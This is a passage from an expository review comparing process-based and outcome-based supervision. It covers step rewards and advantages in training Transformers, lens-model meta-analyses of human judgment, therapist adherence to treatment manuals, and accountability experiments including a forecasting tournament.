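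Suppose instead that the reward for the first inquiry also includes a share γ of the second inquiry's gain. The reward is then .20 + .05γ for the credit score and .45γ for the employer's name, so the officer makes the better choice when γ exceeds .5. At γ = 1, the reward equals the final chance minus the initial 50%, so the better plan gets the higher reward.

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Their models had to identify a hidden target by choosing among tools with different costs. They compared the models in 1,024 situations where an optimal planner would act differently from one that looks only one step ahead. Models trained on the outcome agreed with the optimal planner 88.7% of the time. Models trained on immediate progress agreed with it only 11.4% of the time, and with the one-step planner 86.5% of the time.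 Models trained on a step reward that included a potential-based bonus agreed with the optimal planner 87.9% of the time.

In a separate test with gradually increasing γ, the models switched from short-sighted to nearly optimal choices when γ was between .5 and .7, and the last violations of the condition disappeared between .90 and .95. These tasks were small and artificial, with hand-written scoring rules, so the results support the condition but do not show how often the reward models used in practice meet it.

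### Learning from outcomes alone

A learner may not need step rewards even when they are safe. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward for each run. In their setting, the total is by definition the sum of the true step rewards, so steps and outcomes can't conflict as they did for the loan officer.

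Their method fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then treats the fitted rewards as given. If the fitted reward is too high for one step and too low for the next, the errors can cancel and the total will still match the recorded one, but a new policy that combines steps differently may get a badly wrong score.

This problem is worse when the recorded runs cover less of what the new policy does. Suppose each run has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the recorded actions were picked at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. At any given step, the new policy's action appears in half the recorded runs, so it is only twice as common under the new policy. But the new policy's complete path appears in only about one recorded run in a million. If the learner needed examples of complete paths, learning from outcomes would be impractical.

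Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough. When many runs pass through the same state, the data contain different beginnings joined to different endings. If the errors in the beginnings varied much, they couldn't cancel against all those endings, and some totals would come out wrong. The error in estimating a new policy's value is therefore at most a constant times

√(T³ · C · log(M/δ) / n),

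where n is the number of recorded runs, M is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded runs did. In the example C is 2. For a given C, doubling the number of steps may require up to eight times as many runs, whereas the number of possible paths would go from a million to a trillion.

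Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process-based supervision probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms used to learn from outcomes, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. The theorem offers less support for this claim in language models. The state of a model writing text normally includes everything it has written so far, so once two traces differ, they never pass through the same state again. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, covering every step then amounts to covering every complete path, and C can be enormous. The standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on C, so in this setting we can conclude little from the theory about whether step labels help.

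### Why advantages work and Q-values can mislead

Developers often derive a reward for each step from final outcomes by having a reference policy finish the task from that point. The Q-value of an action is the expected result if the learner takes that action and the reference policy finishes the task. The value V of a state is the expected result if the reference policy acts from that state onward. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus V, which is how much better the action is than what the reference policy would have done.

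Jia and colleagues prove that a learner that maximizes total advantage over a reference policy also maximizes the outcome, even if the reference policy is poor. The expected advantages along any policy's path add up to that policy's expected result minus the reference policy's. Because the reference policy's expected result is the same for every policy being compared, subtracting it doesn't change which one is best. This is what Ng and colleagues call potential-based shaping, with the reference policy's value function V as the potential.

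Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample, which can be illustrated by a student choosing between two methods for solving a problem. An elegant method scores 1 if finished well and 0 otherwise. A routine method scores 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 otherwise. The reference policy picks the elegant method and would finish either method badly.

| Method, finished well | True result | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
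|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Routine | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A student who maximizes the sum of Q-values picks the routine method and loses a third of a point. The Q-value for choosing that method already includes the 1/2 that even a bad finish would earn, and the Q-value for the second step counts it again. Summing advantages avoids this double counting because each advantage includes only the improvement from that step.

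The automatic step labels described earlier estimate the same kind of value as Q. Jia and colleagues therefore call the common practice of using Q-values as rewards theoretically incorrect, although one counterexample can't show how often it does harm. Advantages also work as rewards only when they are added up over all the steps. A student rewarded only for the advantage of the current step would still choose the routine method, because it earns 1/2 at the first step and the elegant one earns 0.

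## Observational studies of human judges and practitioners

The theory shows how much harm wrong weights, inconsistency and missed steps do, but only measurements of real people can show how common these faults are. Psychologists have collected such measurements mostly by comparing people's judgments with what later happened.

### What the lens model studies found

In the 2007 working-paper version of their 2008 meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks, such as predicting a student's grades or a prison inmate's violence. The average task had 19 judges, who made 88 judgments each. Accuracy (r) averaged .55, matching (G) .81, consistency (Rₛ) .80 and predictability (Rₑ) .79. Median matching was .91, so in half the tasks people's weights gave nearly the same scores as the best weights. Some badly matched tasks pulled the average down.

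The lens model equation implies that giving the average judge the best weights would raise accuracy from .55 to about .65. Making the judge perfectly consistent without changing the weights would raise it to about .64, so poor weights and inconsistency reduce accuracy by about the same amount. A judge with neither fault would reach .79, so correcting only the weights would leave more than half of the avoidable loss in accuracy.

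Across the tasks, matching correlated .77 with accuracy, compared with .52 for consistency and .40 for predictability. Most of the correlation between matching and accuracy is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people who weigh the cues correctly get the right answers. Accuracy is mainly the product of matching, consistency and predictability, so it must rise with matching if the other two stay the same. A small change in any of the three changes accuracy by roughly .63 to .65 times as much, so the factor that varies most will correlate best with accuracy. Matching varied most, with a standard deviation of .23, compared with .19 for predictability and .14 for consistency.

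These spreads and the correlations among the components are enough to predict a correlation of about .77 between matching and accuracy, without using the accuracy figures. The correlation would still be about .7 if matching had been unrelated to consistency and predictability. It would have been lower if researchers had chosen tasks that differed more in predictability, even with equally good judges. The main finding is that matching varied so much from task to task.

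### Redundant cues

Karelaia and Hogarth found that people were less accurate when cues were redundant. Accuracy averaged .61 in the 106 tasks with unrelated cues, .53 in the 78 with some redundancy and .54 in the 25 with high redundancy. Matching also fell, from .89 with unrelated cues to .78 with some redundancy and .76 with high redundancy. The flat maximum suggests that people should do better with redundant cues, because misplaced weight then reduces accuracy less.

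Part of the reason is that tasks with redundant cues usually have more cues. Only 15% of the tasks with more than three cues had no redundancy, compared with 56% of those with two cues and 80% of those with three. People match the best weights less well when there are many cues, with G averaging .88 for two or three cues and .71 for more than three. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the number of cues and for predictability, redundancy had no significant effect on accuracy. It was still associated with slightly poorer matching, but this result was significant under one statistical method and just short of significant under another.

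None of this contradicts the mathematics, which gives the loss from a given amount of misplaced weight. The amount people misplace can vary from task to task. If the cues correlate .4, misplacing about 30% more weight cancels the benefit of the correlation, and Karelaia and Hogarth put tasks with average correlations below .4 in the middle group. People may well make larger errors when cues overlap, because it is harder to learn what each one contributes.

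Redundancy among cues seems to hurt beginners and may even help people who have had practice. In tasks where people had no chance to learn, the product of matching and consistency fell from .72 with unrelated cues to .58 with some redundancy and .46 with high redundancy. In tasks with learning trials, the figures were .73, .69 and .83. Several of these groups contain only 12 or 13 tasks.

Small samples could also make matching look worse than it is. In one of the pooled studies, prison staff predicted the behavior of 33 inmates from 17 cues. With about two inmates per cue, chance affects both sets of fitted weights, which tends to lower the correlation between the two weighted sums.

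Performance also depended on how the best weights were spread across the cues. People did best when all the cues deserved equal weight (accuracy .66, matching .91). They did worst when each cue outweighed all the less important ones together, as in the officer's scoring of 4, 2 and 1 (.51 and .80). Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people expect simple environments and tend to weight cues evenly. Because of the flat maximum, even weighting lowers accuracy only slightly unless one cue dominates.

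### Models of judges, and the corrected figures

Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that models of the judges would reach an accuracy of .64, against .55 for the judges themselves, but the gain was .11 for novices and only .01 for experts. C averaged .17 in the experts' tasks and .03 in the novices', so the experts were probably using something that the formulas left out. The estimates also favor the models somewhat, because Karelaia and Hogarth took C to be zero for the many papers that didn't report it, and they calculated the models' accuracy from the equation instead of testing the models on new cases.

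In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) left out tasks in which people received feedback, on the grounds that professionals seldom get any. In the remaining 49 tasks, the judges' accuracy was .39 and the models' was .46. They then corrected for measurement error, using figures such as the .73 correlation between doctors' first and second judgments of the same cases. This raised the judges' accuracy to .45 and the models' to .62.

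They report a corrected gain of .23, which is the models' corrected accuracy minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy. The gain is .17 when both accuracies are treated the same way.

Even .17 is probably too high. Part of the correction is for the judges' unreliability. A model removes that unreliability, so a fair comparison should leave it in the judges' score. Correcting for it shouldn't raise G either, because random errors don't change the proportions of the fitted weights. Errors in the recorded outcomes should be corrected for, but they lower the judge's and the model's correlations by the same factor. Kaufmann and colleagues' correction raised predictability from .73 to .81, which suggests a factor of about 1.1. Correcting for these errors would therefore raise a gain of .07 to about .08.

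Kaufmann and Wittmann used a somewhat larger set of 52 tasks and again found an uncorrected gain of .07, with .12 for novices and .03 for experts. They count 42 tasks as favoring the models, but their table shows 35 gains, 6 ties (to two decimal places) and 11 losses, which is still a clear majority. They also give the corrected gain of .23, but this is not independent confirmation because they took the underlying figures from the 2013 paper. After correction, the gain is larger for experts (.22) than for novices (.17). Only one study in the collection compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and its four weather-forecasting tasks all showed a gain of zero.

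### Random weights and equal weights

Formulas with random weights predicted outcomes about as well on average as models fitted to human judges, or better, when only the direction of each cue's weight was set correctly. Dawes (1972) reported this in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, after a research assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each of several prediction tasks. Dawes had thought in 1971 that the judges' weights contained valuable expertise, and now wrote "I was wrong". His earlier explanation was that models beat the judges they are fitted to because they extract valid principles that the judges follow poorly.

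Dawes and Corrigan published a fuller comparison in 1974, which Dawes reproduced in 1979. The figures are correlations with the criterion.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinicians | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
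| The same grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Random weights were more accurate than the judges in four tasks and tied with them in the fifth. They were more accurate than the models of the judges in three. The judges' weights did clearly better than random ones only in the ellipse task, where people learned the true value after every trial. Equal weights were more accurate than the models of the judges in all five tasks. For most of these tasks, then, a trainee who copied an expert's exact weights would have gained nothing over one who added up the same cues.

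The formulas still depended on people to supply the cues. In one study that Dawes describes, pathologists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them. A supervisor who checked only whether the pathologists had noticed the right features would not have discovered that their overall ratings were poor predictors.

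The one published exception that Dawes knew of was a study by Libby, who gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 had gone bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers. Whether the models did better than the officers therefore depended on how the analyst had prepared the ratios. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better.

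Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated the effects of poor weights from those of inconsistent weights, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings with random positive weights, using either the same weights for every candidate or new weights for each one. They repeated both procedures 10,000 times. The table gives correlations with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. For the random weights, these are averages over the repetitions.

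| Sample | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | One set of random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 |
| Food retailer, 1980–1988 | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 |
| Food retailer, 1989–1999 | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 |

All 10,000 fixed sets of random weights predicted performance better than the psychologists did at the food retailer, and 77% of them did at the financial company. At the retailer, the psychologists predicted performance hardly better than someone who changed the weights at random from one candidate to the next.

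Yu and Kuncel conclude that consistency matters more than having the right weights. Their simulations show this for formulas, where drawing new weights each time roughly halved the correlation. It is less certain that inconsistency explains the psychologists' results, because each sample combines the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, most of whom saw too few candidates to be studied individually. If some were stricter than others, their pooled ratings would predict poorly even if each psychologist was perfectly consistent.

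Hiring may also have distorted the comparison, because supervisors can rate only people who got the job. If the companies hired mainly on the overall rating, everyone they hired would have had a high one, which would have lowered that rating's correlation with performance more than the formulas'. The formulas also drew on the psychologists' skill, since the seven ratings were expert judgments.

### Therapists and treatment manuals

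In psychotherapy, researchers can study steps instead of weights. Many treatments have a manual that sets out what the therapist should do. Researchers rate *adherence*, how closely a therapist follows the manual, and *competence*, how skillfully the therapist delivers the treatment, and then test whether either predicts how much patients improve. If following the right steps ensured good results, adherence should predict improvement.

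On average, therapists' adherence to a treatment and their competence in delivering it barely predict patients' outcomes. In a 2010 review, *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber suggest one explanation for their results is that adherence and competence "play little role in determining symptom change", though they advise caution because the studies disagreed so much. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019) covered 35 studies of younger patients in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome*. They found a statistically significant link between adherence and outcome, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes, according to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025).

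Collyer and colleagues may have underestimated the link because of how they handled results reported with too few figures to calculate their size. They entered the non-significant results as zero and left out the significant ones, and both choices pull the average toward zero.

Therapists' competence correlates somewhat more strongly with outcome. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) cites meta-analyses that found correlations of .03 to .17 across different therapies. For cognitive-behavioral therapy, which aims to change patients' habits of thought and action, another meta-analysis found .38 for depression and .24 for mixed disorders. But it is easier to look skillful with a cooperative patient, so some of this correlation may reflect the patients' influence on the therapists.

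Adherence may predict improvement so weakly because it varies little among therapists in trials, who usually receive training and supervision to keep them close to the manual. Suppose adherence correlates .30 with improvement among therapists in general, and training and supervision narrow the spread of adherence to a third of its usual size. The correlation within the trial will then be about .10. Unreliable ratings lower it further, and some researchers rated only one or two sessions from a whole course of therapy. If this explanation is right, following the manual could matter a good deal, but studies of well-supervised therapists couldn't show it.

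Alternatively, many ways of doing therapy may work about equally well, so that a therapist who departs from one good method usually ends up using another. This would be a flat maximum for treatments. Critics of manuals point out that trials often don't test whether each part of a treatment contributes anything. But general equivalence doesn't explain why the link between adherence and results differs between treatments. Collyer and colleagues cite considerable evidence that adherence predicts results in multisystemic therapy, a program for antisocial teenagers, and less consistent evidence for cognitive-behavioral therapy. Some manuals may contain more steps that matter than others.

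Therapists may also adapt to their patients. Suppose half of a clinic's patients do best when the therapist follows the manual closely, and half do best when the therapist follows it loosely. A therapist who uses the better approach for each patient may get equally good results with both groups. Adherence and improvement will then be uncorrelated, even though switching any patient to the other approach would make that patient's results worse.

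Some individual studies fit this account. In research that Collyer and colleagues describe, closer adherence predicted worse results for patients with little motivation and made no difference for motivated ones. Other researchers found that strict adherence was associated with worse results when therapist and patient had a poor working relationship. There is also some evidence that moderate adherence works best. If so, a linear correlation could be close to zero even if adherence affected results.

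Adaptation can also bias the figures in the other direction. If therapists depart from the manual mainly with the most troubled patients, and those patients recover less however they are treated, then low adherence will go with poor results and the manual will look more useful than it is. So the difficulty of treating some patients doesn't by itself explain why the link between adherence and outcomes is weak. The departures would also have to help, or therapists would have to follow the manual more closely when treatment was going badly. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign therapists either to follow the manual closely or to be free to depart from it.

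## Experiments that hold people to their process or to their results

Researchers can randomly assign people more easily in a laboratory than in a clinic. Since the 1950s, psychologists have taught people invented judgment tasks, such as predicting a number from three or four cues, and varied the feedback each person received on their performance. In later experiments, they also varied whether people had to answer for how they reached their judgments or for how accurate those judgments were.

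### Three kinds of feedback

A trainer can use three kinds of information to try to improve a new loan officer's judgment. The first is outcome feedback, which is whether each borrower repaid. The second is the officer's own weights, which the trainer estimates from the officer's decisions. These show how much each fact about a borrower influenced the officer. The third is task information, the true weights, which show how much each fact predicts repayment. "Cognitive feedback" sometimes means only the officer's own weights and sometimes a package that also includes task information.

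In 1989, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed experiments on cognitive feedback, which they divided into information about the task, information about the judge's policy, and information about how the two relate. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, the review showed that people learn more from task information than from seeing their own weights. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues then tested the three parts separately in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, reports that this experiment showed task information was the necessary part.

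Outcome feedback has a poor record in uncertain tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth cite *Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Hammond, Summers and Deane, 1973) as evidence that seeing the right answers can even hinder learning. One likely reason is that outcomes partly reflect luck. Suppose applicants of a certain kind score 50 on average on some measure of repayment, with a standard deviation of 10. If an officer moves their estimate halfway toward each new outcome, the estimates will keep varying around 50 with a standard deviation of 5.8. Moving only a tenth of the way each time reduces this to 2.3, but the officer then learns more slowly. An officer who knows the average from the start avoids both problems.

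Luck can't be the whole explanation. Adelman (1981) found that cognitive feedback led to more accurate judgments than outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the answer perfectly, as long as the subject matter gave no hint about how the task worked. Even without luck, people who see only outcomes have to work out the weights of several cues from a series of single answers.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in experiments where people could learn. They measured performance as the product of matching (G) and consistency (Rₛ), which leaves out how predictable the task is.

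| Feedback | Tasks | G·Rₛ at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | .49 | .28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | .53 | .17 |
| Own weights | 25 | .48 | .25 |
| Task information | 19 | .35 | .35 |

Some tasks appear in more than one row because the experimenters combined several kinds of feedback. People with task information gained the most, but they also started lowest and finished no higher than the others. The case for task information therefore depends on a regression that adjusts for the starting level and other features of the tasks. In that regression, task information added .08 to .12 to the gain in matching and consistency combined, depending on the statistical method. Feedback about outcomes or about people's own weights had no detectable effect. When Karelaia and Hogarth repeated the analysis for accuracy, no kind of feedback had a significant effect.

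It may also help less when the cues are simple yes-or-no facts. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, 972 people each made 300 predictions from such cues. No kind of additional feedback improved performance, and every kind except the percentage of correct answers made it worse. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three later experiments in which additional feedback did help with such cues when it let people work out which way each cue pointed. The flat maximum may explain why knowing the directions would be enough.

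Feedback often backfires in other kinds of work too. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 results and found that feedback raised performance by .41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. They also found that feedback helped less when it drew attention away from the task and toward the self, which might partly explain why people gain so little from seeing their own weights.

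### Having to justify a judgment

People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached their judgments, while people under outcome accountability expect to be evaluated only on their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in 1996 and likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, since it demands success without any guidance on how to achieve it.

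Process accountability leads people to use more information, but not always better information. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that the process-accountable people in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study considered irrelevant facts more often. Their overall accuracy didn't improve, but in one experiment their calibration did, so that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In another, they became better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened.

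Later experiments also found that accountability changed how people worked. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), professional regulators and students received a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' decision times and recall of the facts, and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. These are all improvements in process, but *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people who focused on process also made better funding decisions than people who focused on outcomes.

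### Cues that add up and cues that interact

The benefit of process accountability may depend on how the cues combine. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the answer was a weighted sum of the cues, but not when the cues interacted.

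In the task Sluga describes in *Hour of Judgment*, people predicted how popular phones for the elderly were from each phone's color, size, shape and keyboard layout, and saw the true figure after each prediction. The experimenters told one group that they would later have to justify how they could determine a phone's popularity, and that only the quality of the argument would count. They told the other group that only accuracy would count. Some people in each group could win a bonus.

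De Langhe and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two ways of judging. In cue abstraction, people learn how much each cue matters and add up the effects, as a loan officer might by giving points for a clean history and a steady job. In exemplar memory, they recall similar cases and answer accordingly, as the officer might by thinking of a past applicant who seemed much the same. Having to justify a judgment encourages people to add up the effects carefully, which works when the answer is a sum. It does little to help them recall similar cases, and recall is more useful when the effect of one cue depends on another.

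De Langhe and colleagues report only that process accountability lost its advantage when cues interacted, and Sluga describes the two groups' accuracy on that task as very similar. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) goes further and describes the study as showing that outcome accountability improved performance when cues interacted.

Sluga repeated the experiment with additive cues, using students from the same pool, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. In a second version, two of the four cues had nothing to do with popularity. Process accountability again seemed to improve accuracy, but only by about half as much as in the original study, and Sluga calls the statistical evidence much more equivocal. Sluga also found some evidence that process-accountable people could state more accurately how the cues worked. Their confidence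 was about as well calibrated as that of outcome-accountable people, so Sluga didn't reproduce that part of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's results.

### Justifications that changed nothing

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by working out which strategy each person used. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. With each feature x scored from 0 to 5, the true answer was

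y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5.

The products make the features interact, so recalling similar bugs works better than adding up points. People judged 25 bugs ten times each and learned the right answer after every judgment. On 20 of these 250 trials, chosen at random, one group had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. Better explanations raised their chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group only stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third did neither. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs four times each without feedback.

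The second experiment used an additive rule, y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, and compared 55 people who justified their judgments with 55 who didn't. If justification encourages cue abstraction, it should have reduced accuracy in the first experiment and increased it in the second.

| | Interacting cues | Additive cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on new bugs, with justification | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Average error on new bugs, without | 5.5 | 5.8 |
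| Share using cue abstraction, with justification | 49% | 78% |
| Share using cue abstraction, without | 44% | 87% |
| Bayes factor for an effect on accuracy | .18 | .09 |
| Bayes factor for an effect on strategy | .002 | .056 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The figure of .18 means the results of the first experiment are about five and a half times as likely if the groups don't differ in accuracy as if they do. The figure of .09 means the results are about 11 times as likely if there was no improvement as if there was one. The evidence against a change in strategy is stronger, at about 500 to 1 in the first experiment and 18 to 1 in the second. During training in the second experiment, a test that allowed for harm as well as benefit was inconclusive (.56), so a small harmful effect remains possible there.

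Justifying a judgment made people slightly less confident in it. The quality of their justifications barely correlated with their errors at the end of training (−.03 and −.16). People mostly mentioned superficial features of the bugs. A supervisor who read the justifications would have learned little about who judged well.

These results seem to contradict those of de Langhe and colleagues, who compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues instead compared it with no accountability, and they suggest that outcome accountability may make people's judgments worse. If so, process accountability could have looked good in de Langhe and colleagues' comparison without improving anything. The design used by Hoffmann and colleagues complicates this explanation because everyone earned money for accurate judgments on every trial, so the people who justified their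 judgments were accountable for both process and results. Twenty justifications in 250 trials may also have been too few to change anyone's habits.

### What the laboratory groups were really told

Patil and colleagues raise objections to applying such experiments to workplaces. Experimenters usually leave "good process" undefined, so people have to think of a defense that would satisfy almost anyone, which encourages balanced thinking. Employers normally have a manual, and employees can satisfy them by following it, whether or not the manual is any good.

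The groups may also have received different social signals. Process-accountable people often expected an interview about their thinking, which could make them feel like valued contributors. Outcome-accountable people often got nothing more than a bonus for doing well. Patil and colleagues argue that changing a word or two can turn a request into a demand. They therefore find it plausible, though they don't claim to have shown, that part of the advantage of process accountability comes from friendlier treatment.

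Process accountability can also cause mistakes. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which having to justify a choice made people more susceptible to the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. People can easily justify the better option by saying it beats the decoy, even when that comparison is irrelevant to the choice between the two best options.

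### The forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues (2017) tested accountability in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 forecasters gave probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, such as a North Korean long-range missile test. There were 137 questions, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

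Everyone first took a 90-minute online course on good forecasting practice, which covered considering how often similar events had happened before, when to revise a forecast and how to learn from mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy or both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams. People in the accuracy group received the same advice about method but could ignore it without penalty.

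The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from four behaviors that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their written explanations, how many news stories they opened, and how many longer analytical comments they wrote. A statistical procedure had selected these behaviors, and Chang and colleagues weighted them equally. The other half came from other trained forecasters, an average of about 11 per explanation, who rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied what the course taught. Forecasters knew in general terms how the behavioral half worked, but not which behaviors counted.

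Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. With two options, a forecaster who gives 75% to the correct one scores .25² + .25² = .125, and one who gives each option 50% scores .5.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages, with lower scores indicating better accuracy. The group held accountable for process scored .33, the group held accountable for both process and accuracy scored .30, and the group held accountable for accuracy scored .28. On questions with two options, a forecaster would score .28 by always assigning a 63% probability to the correct option, and .33 by always assigning it 59%.

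For individual forecasters, the gap between the process and accuracy groups was much smaller, at about .018, and it didn't show up on a second measure of accuracy. The gap can differ between individual and averaged forecasts because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. The squared error of a group's average forecast is lower than its members' average squared error by exactly the variance of their forecasts. If the two gaps can be roughly compared, the accuracy group's members must have disagreed more and so gained more from averaging. Being held to the same guidelines may have made the process group's mistakes more alike, though Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

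The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over time. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because standard practice protects beginners from common mistakes. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones. The accuracy group's average forecast was also better than the process group's by a margin that grew between the opening and closing of a question. Individuals accountable for both process and accuracy were about as accurate throughout as those accountable only for accuracy.

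Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge, although the process group's own forecasts were less accurate. Other forecasters changed their forecast 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the group accountable for both process and accuracy and 8.2% for the accuracy group. About 85% of all changes were improvements, and the average improvement was similar whichever group wrote the explanation. A thousand readings would lead to about 90 improved forecasts with explanations from the process group and 70 with explanations from the accuracy group.

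### Why a well-founded process score fell short

Rewarding good process led to worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy, even though the four behaviors in the process score had predicted accuracy for three years. The course had also improved forecasts in earlier experiments, and during the tournament, people who reported using the guidelines were more accurate, whichever group they were in.

A behavior can predict accuracy without causing much of it. Curious forecasters may open more news stories and also forecast better, but a reward for opening stories doesn't make anyone curious. The behaviors may be proxies, like direct deposit in the earlier lending example. Forecasters didn't know exactly which behaviors counted, so they couldn't easily game that half of the score. They could still put effort into making their explanations persuasive instead of improving their forecasts.

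Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the particular score they designed. More detailed feedback on each guideline might have helped the process group. That group learned how each question turned out but received a full breakdown of its accuracy only at the end of the season, while the accuracy group received scores about three times a month. The two groups therefore differed in the feedback they received as well as in what they were rewarded for.

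A separate group with no accountability scored .41, worse than both accountable groups. Chang and colleagues estimate that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability, but they hadn't randomly assigned people to the no-accountability group along with the others. Its members came in through media coverage, met fewer entry requirements, and received neither training nor feedback. Training probably wasn't the reason for the gap, because outcome-accountable forecasters did about as well without it (.27) as with it (.28). But much of the gap could still come from differences in who joined or in the feedback they got.

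### Which tasks favor which kind of accountability

Process accountability is most likely to work when somebody already knows a good process. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a simple additive rule and found that those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow it. Patil and colleagues take this to mean that outcome accountability encourages people to look for something better, which is useful if something better exists. If a rule is right 75% of the time and its errors can't be predicted, someone who follows it in 80% of cases and does the opposite in the others will be right only 65% of the time. But Sluga cites an experiment in which people did better under outcome accountability because the prescribed process didn't suit the task.

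Stable tasks also favor process accountability, because process scores are based on what worked in the past. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 1999 that outcome accountability made pilots in a flight simulator better at improvising when conditions changed, which fits the accuracy group's growing lead in the tournament. But the tournament also lasted longer than the laboratory studies, used different people and defined good process differently, so stability may not be the main reason its result differed. The theory isn't settled either, since *The effect of process and outcome accountability on individual exploration* predicts that process accountability will lead people to try more new ideas and that outcome accountability will keep them to familiar ones.

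Additive cues help because people can put an additive rule into words and check whether they are following it. The evidence for this is weaker than it appeared in the original three studies, because Sluga found a smaller effect and Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment showed no benefit over no accountability. There is also a practical limit because, as Chang and colleagues point out, the more precisely an employer can define good process, the easier it is to give the job to an algorithm.

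A bank could therefore reasonably hold its officers to a checklist as long as the same few facts keep predicting repayment. If the largest employer in town closes, an officer who answers only for the checklist has little reason to notice that job tenure no longer predicts repayment. Rewarding both process and results would give the officer a reason to check. In the tournament, individuals rewarded for both forecast about as accurately as those rewarded for accuracy alone, and their explanations changed other people's minds nearly as often as the process group's.

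## Experiments on shortcuts in trained models

Researchers can retrain a neural network a hundred times and compare the results, which they can't do with a loan officer. They can also control which cues predict the answer in the network's training data. Shortcuts are cues that work in training but fail when conditions change. In most experiments on them, researchers train models that score alike on ordinary test cases, then make new cases in which two cues that used to go together point to different answers. Each model's answers to these show which cue it was using.

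### Stars, moons and corners

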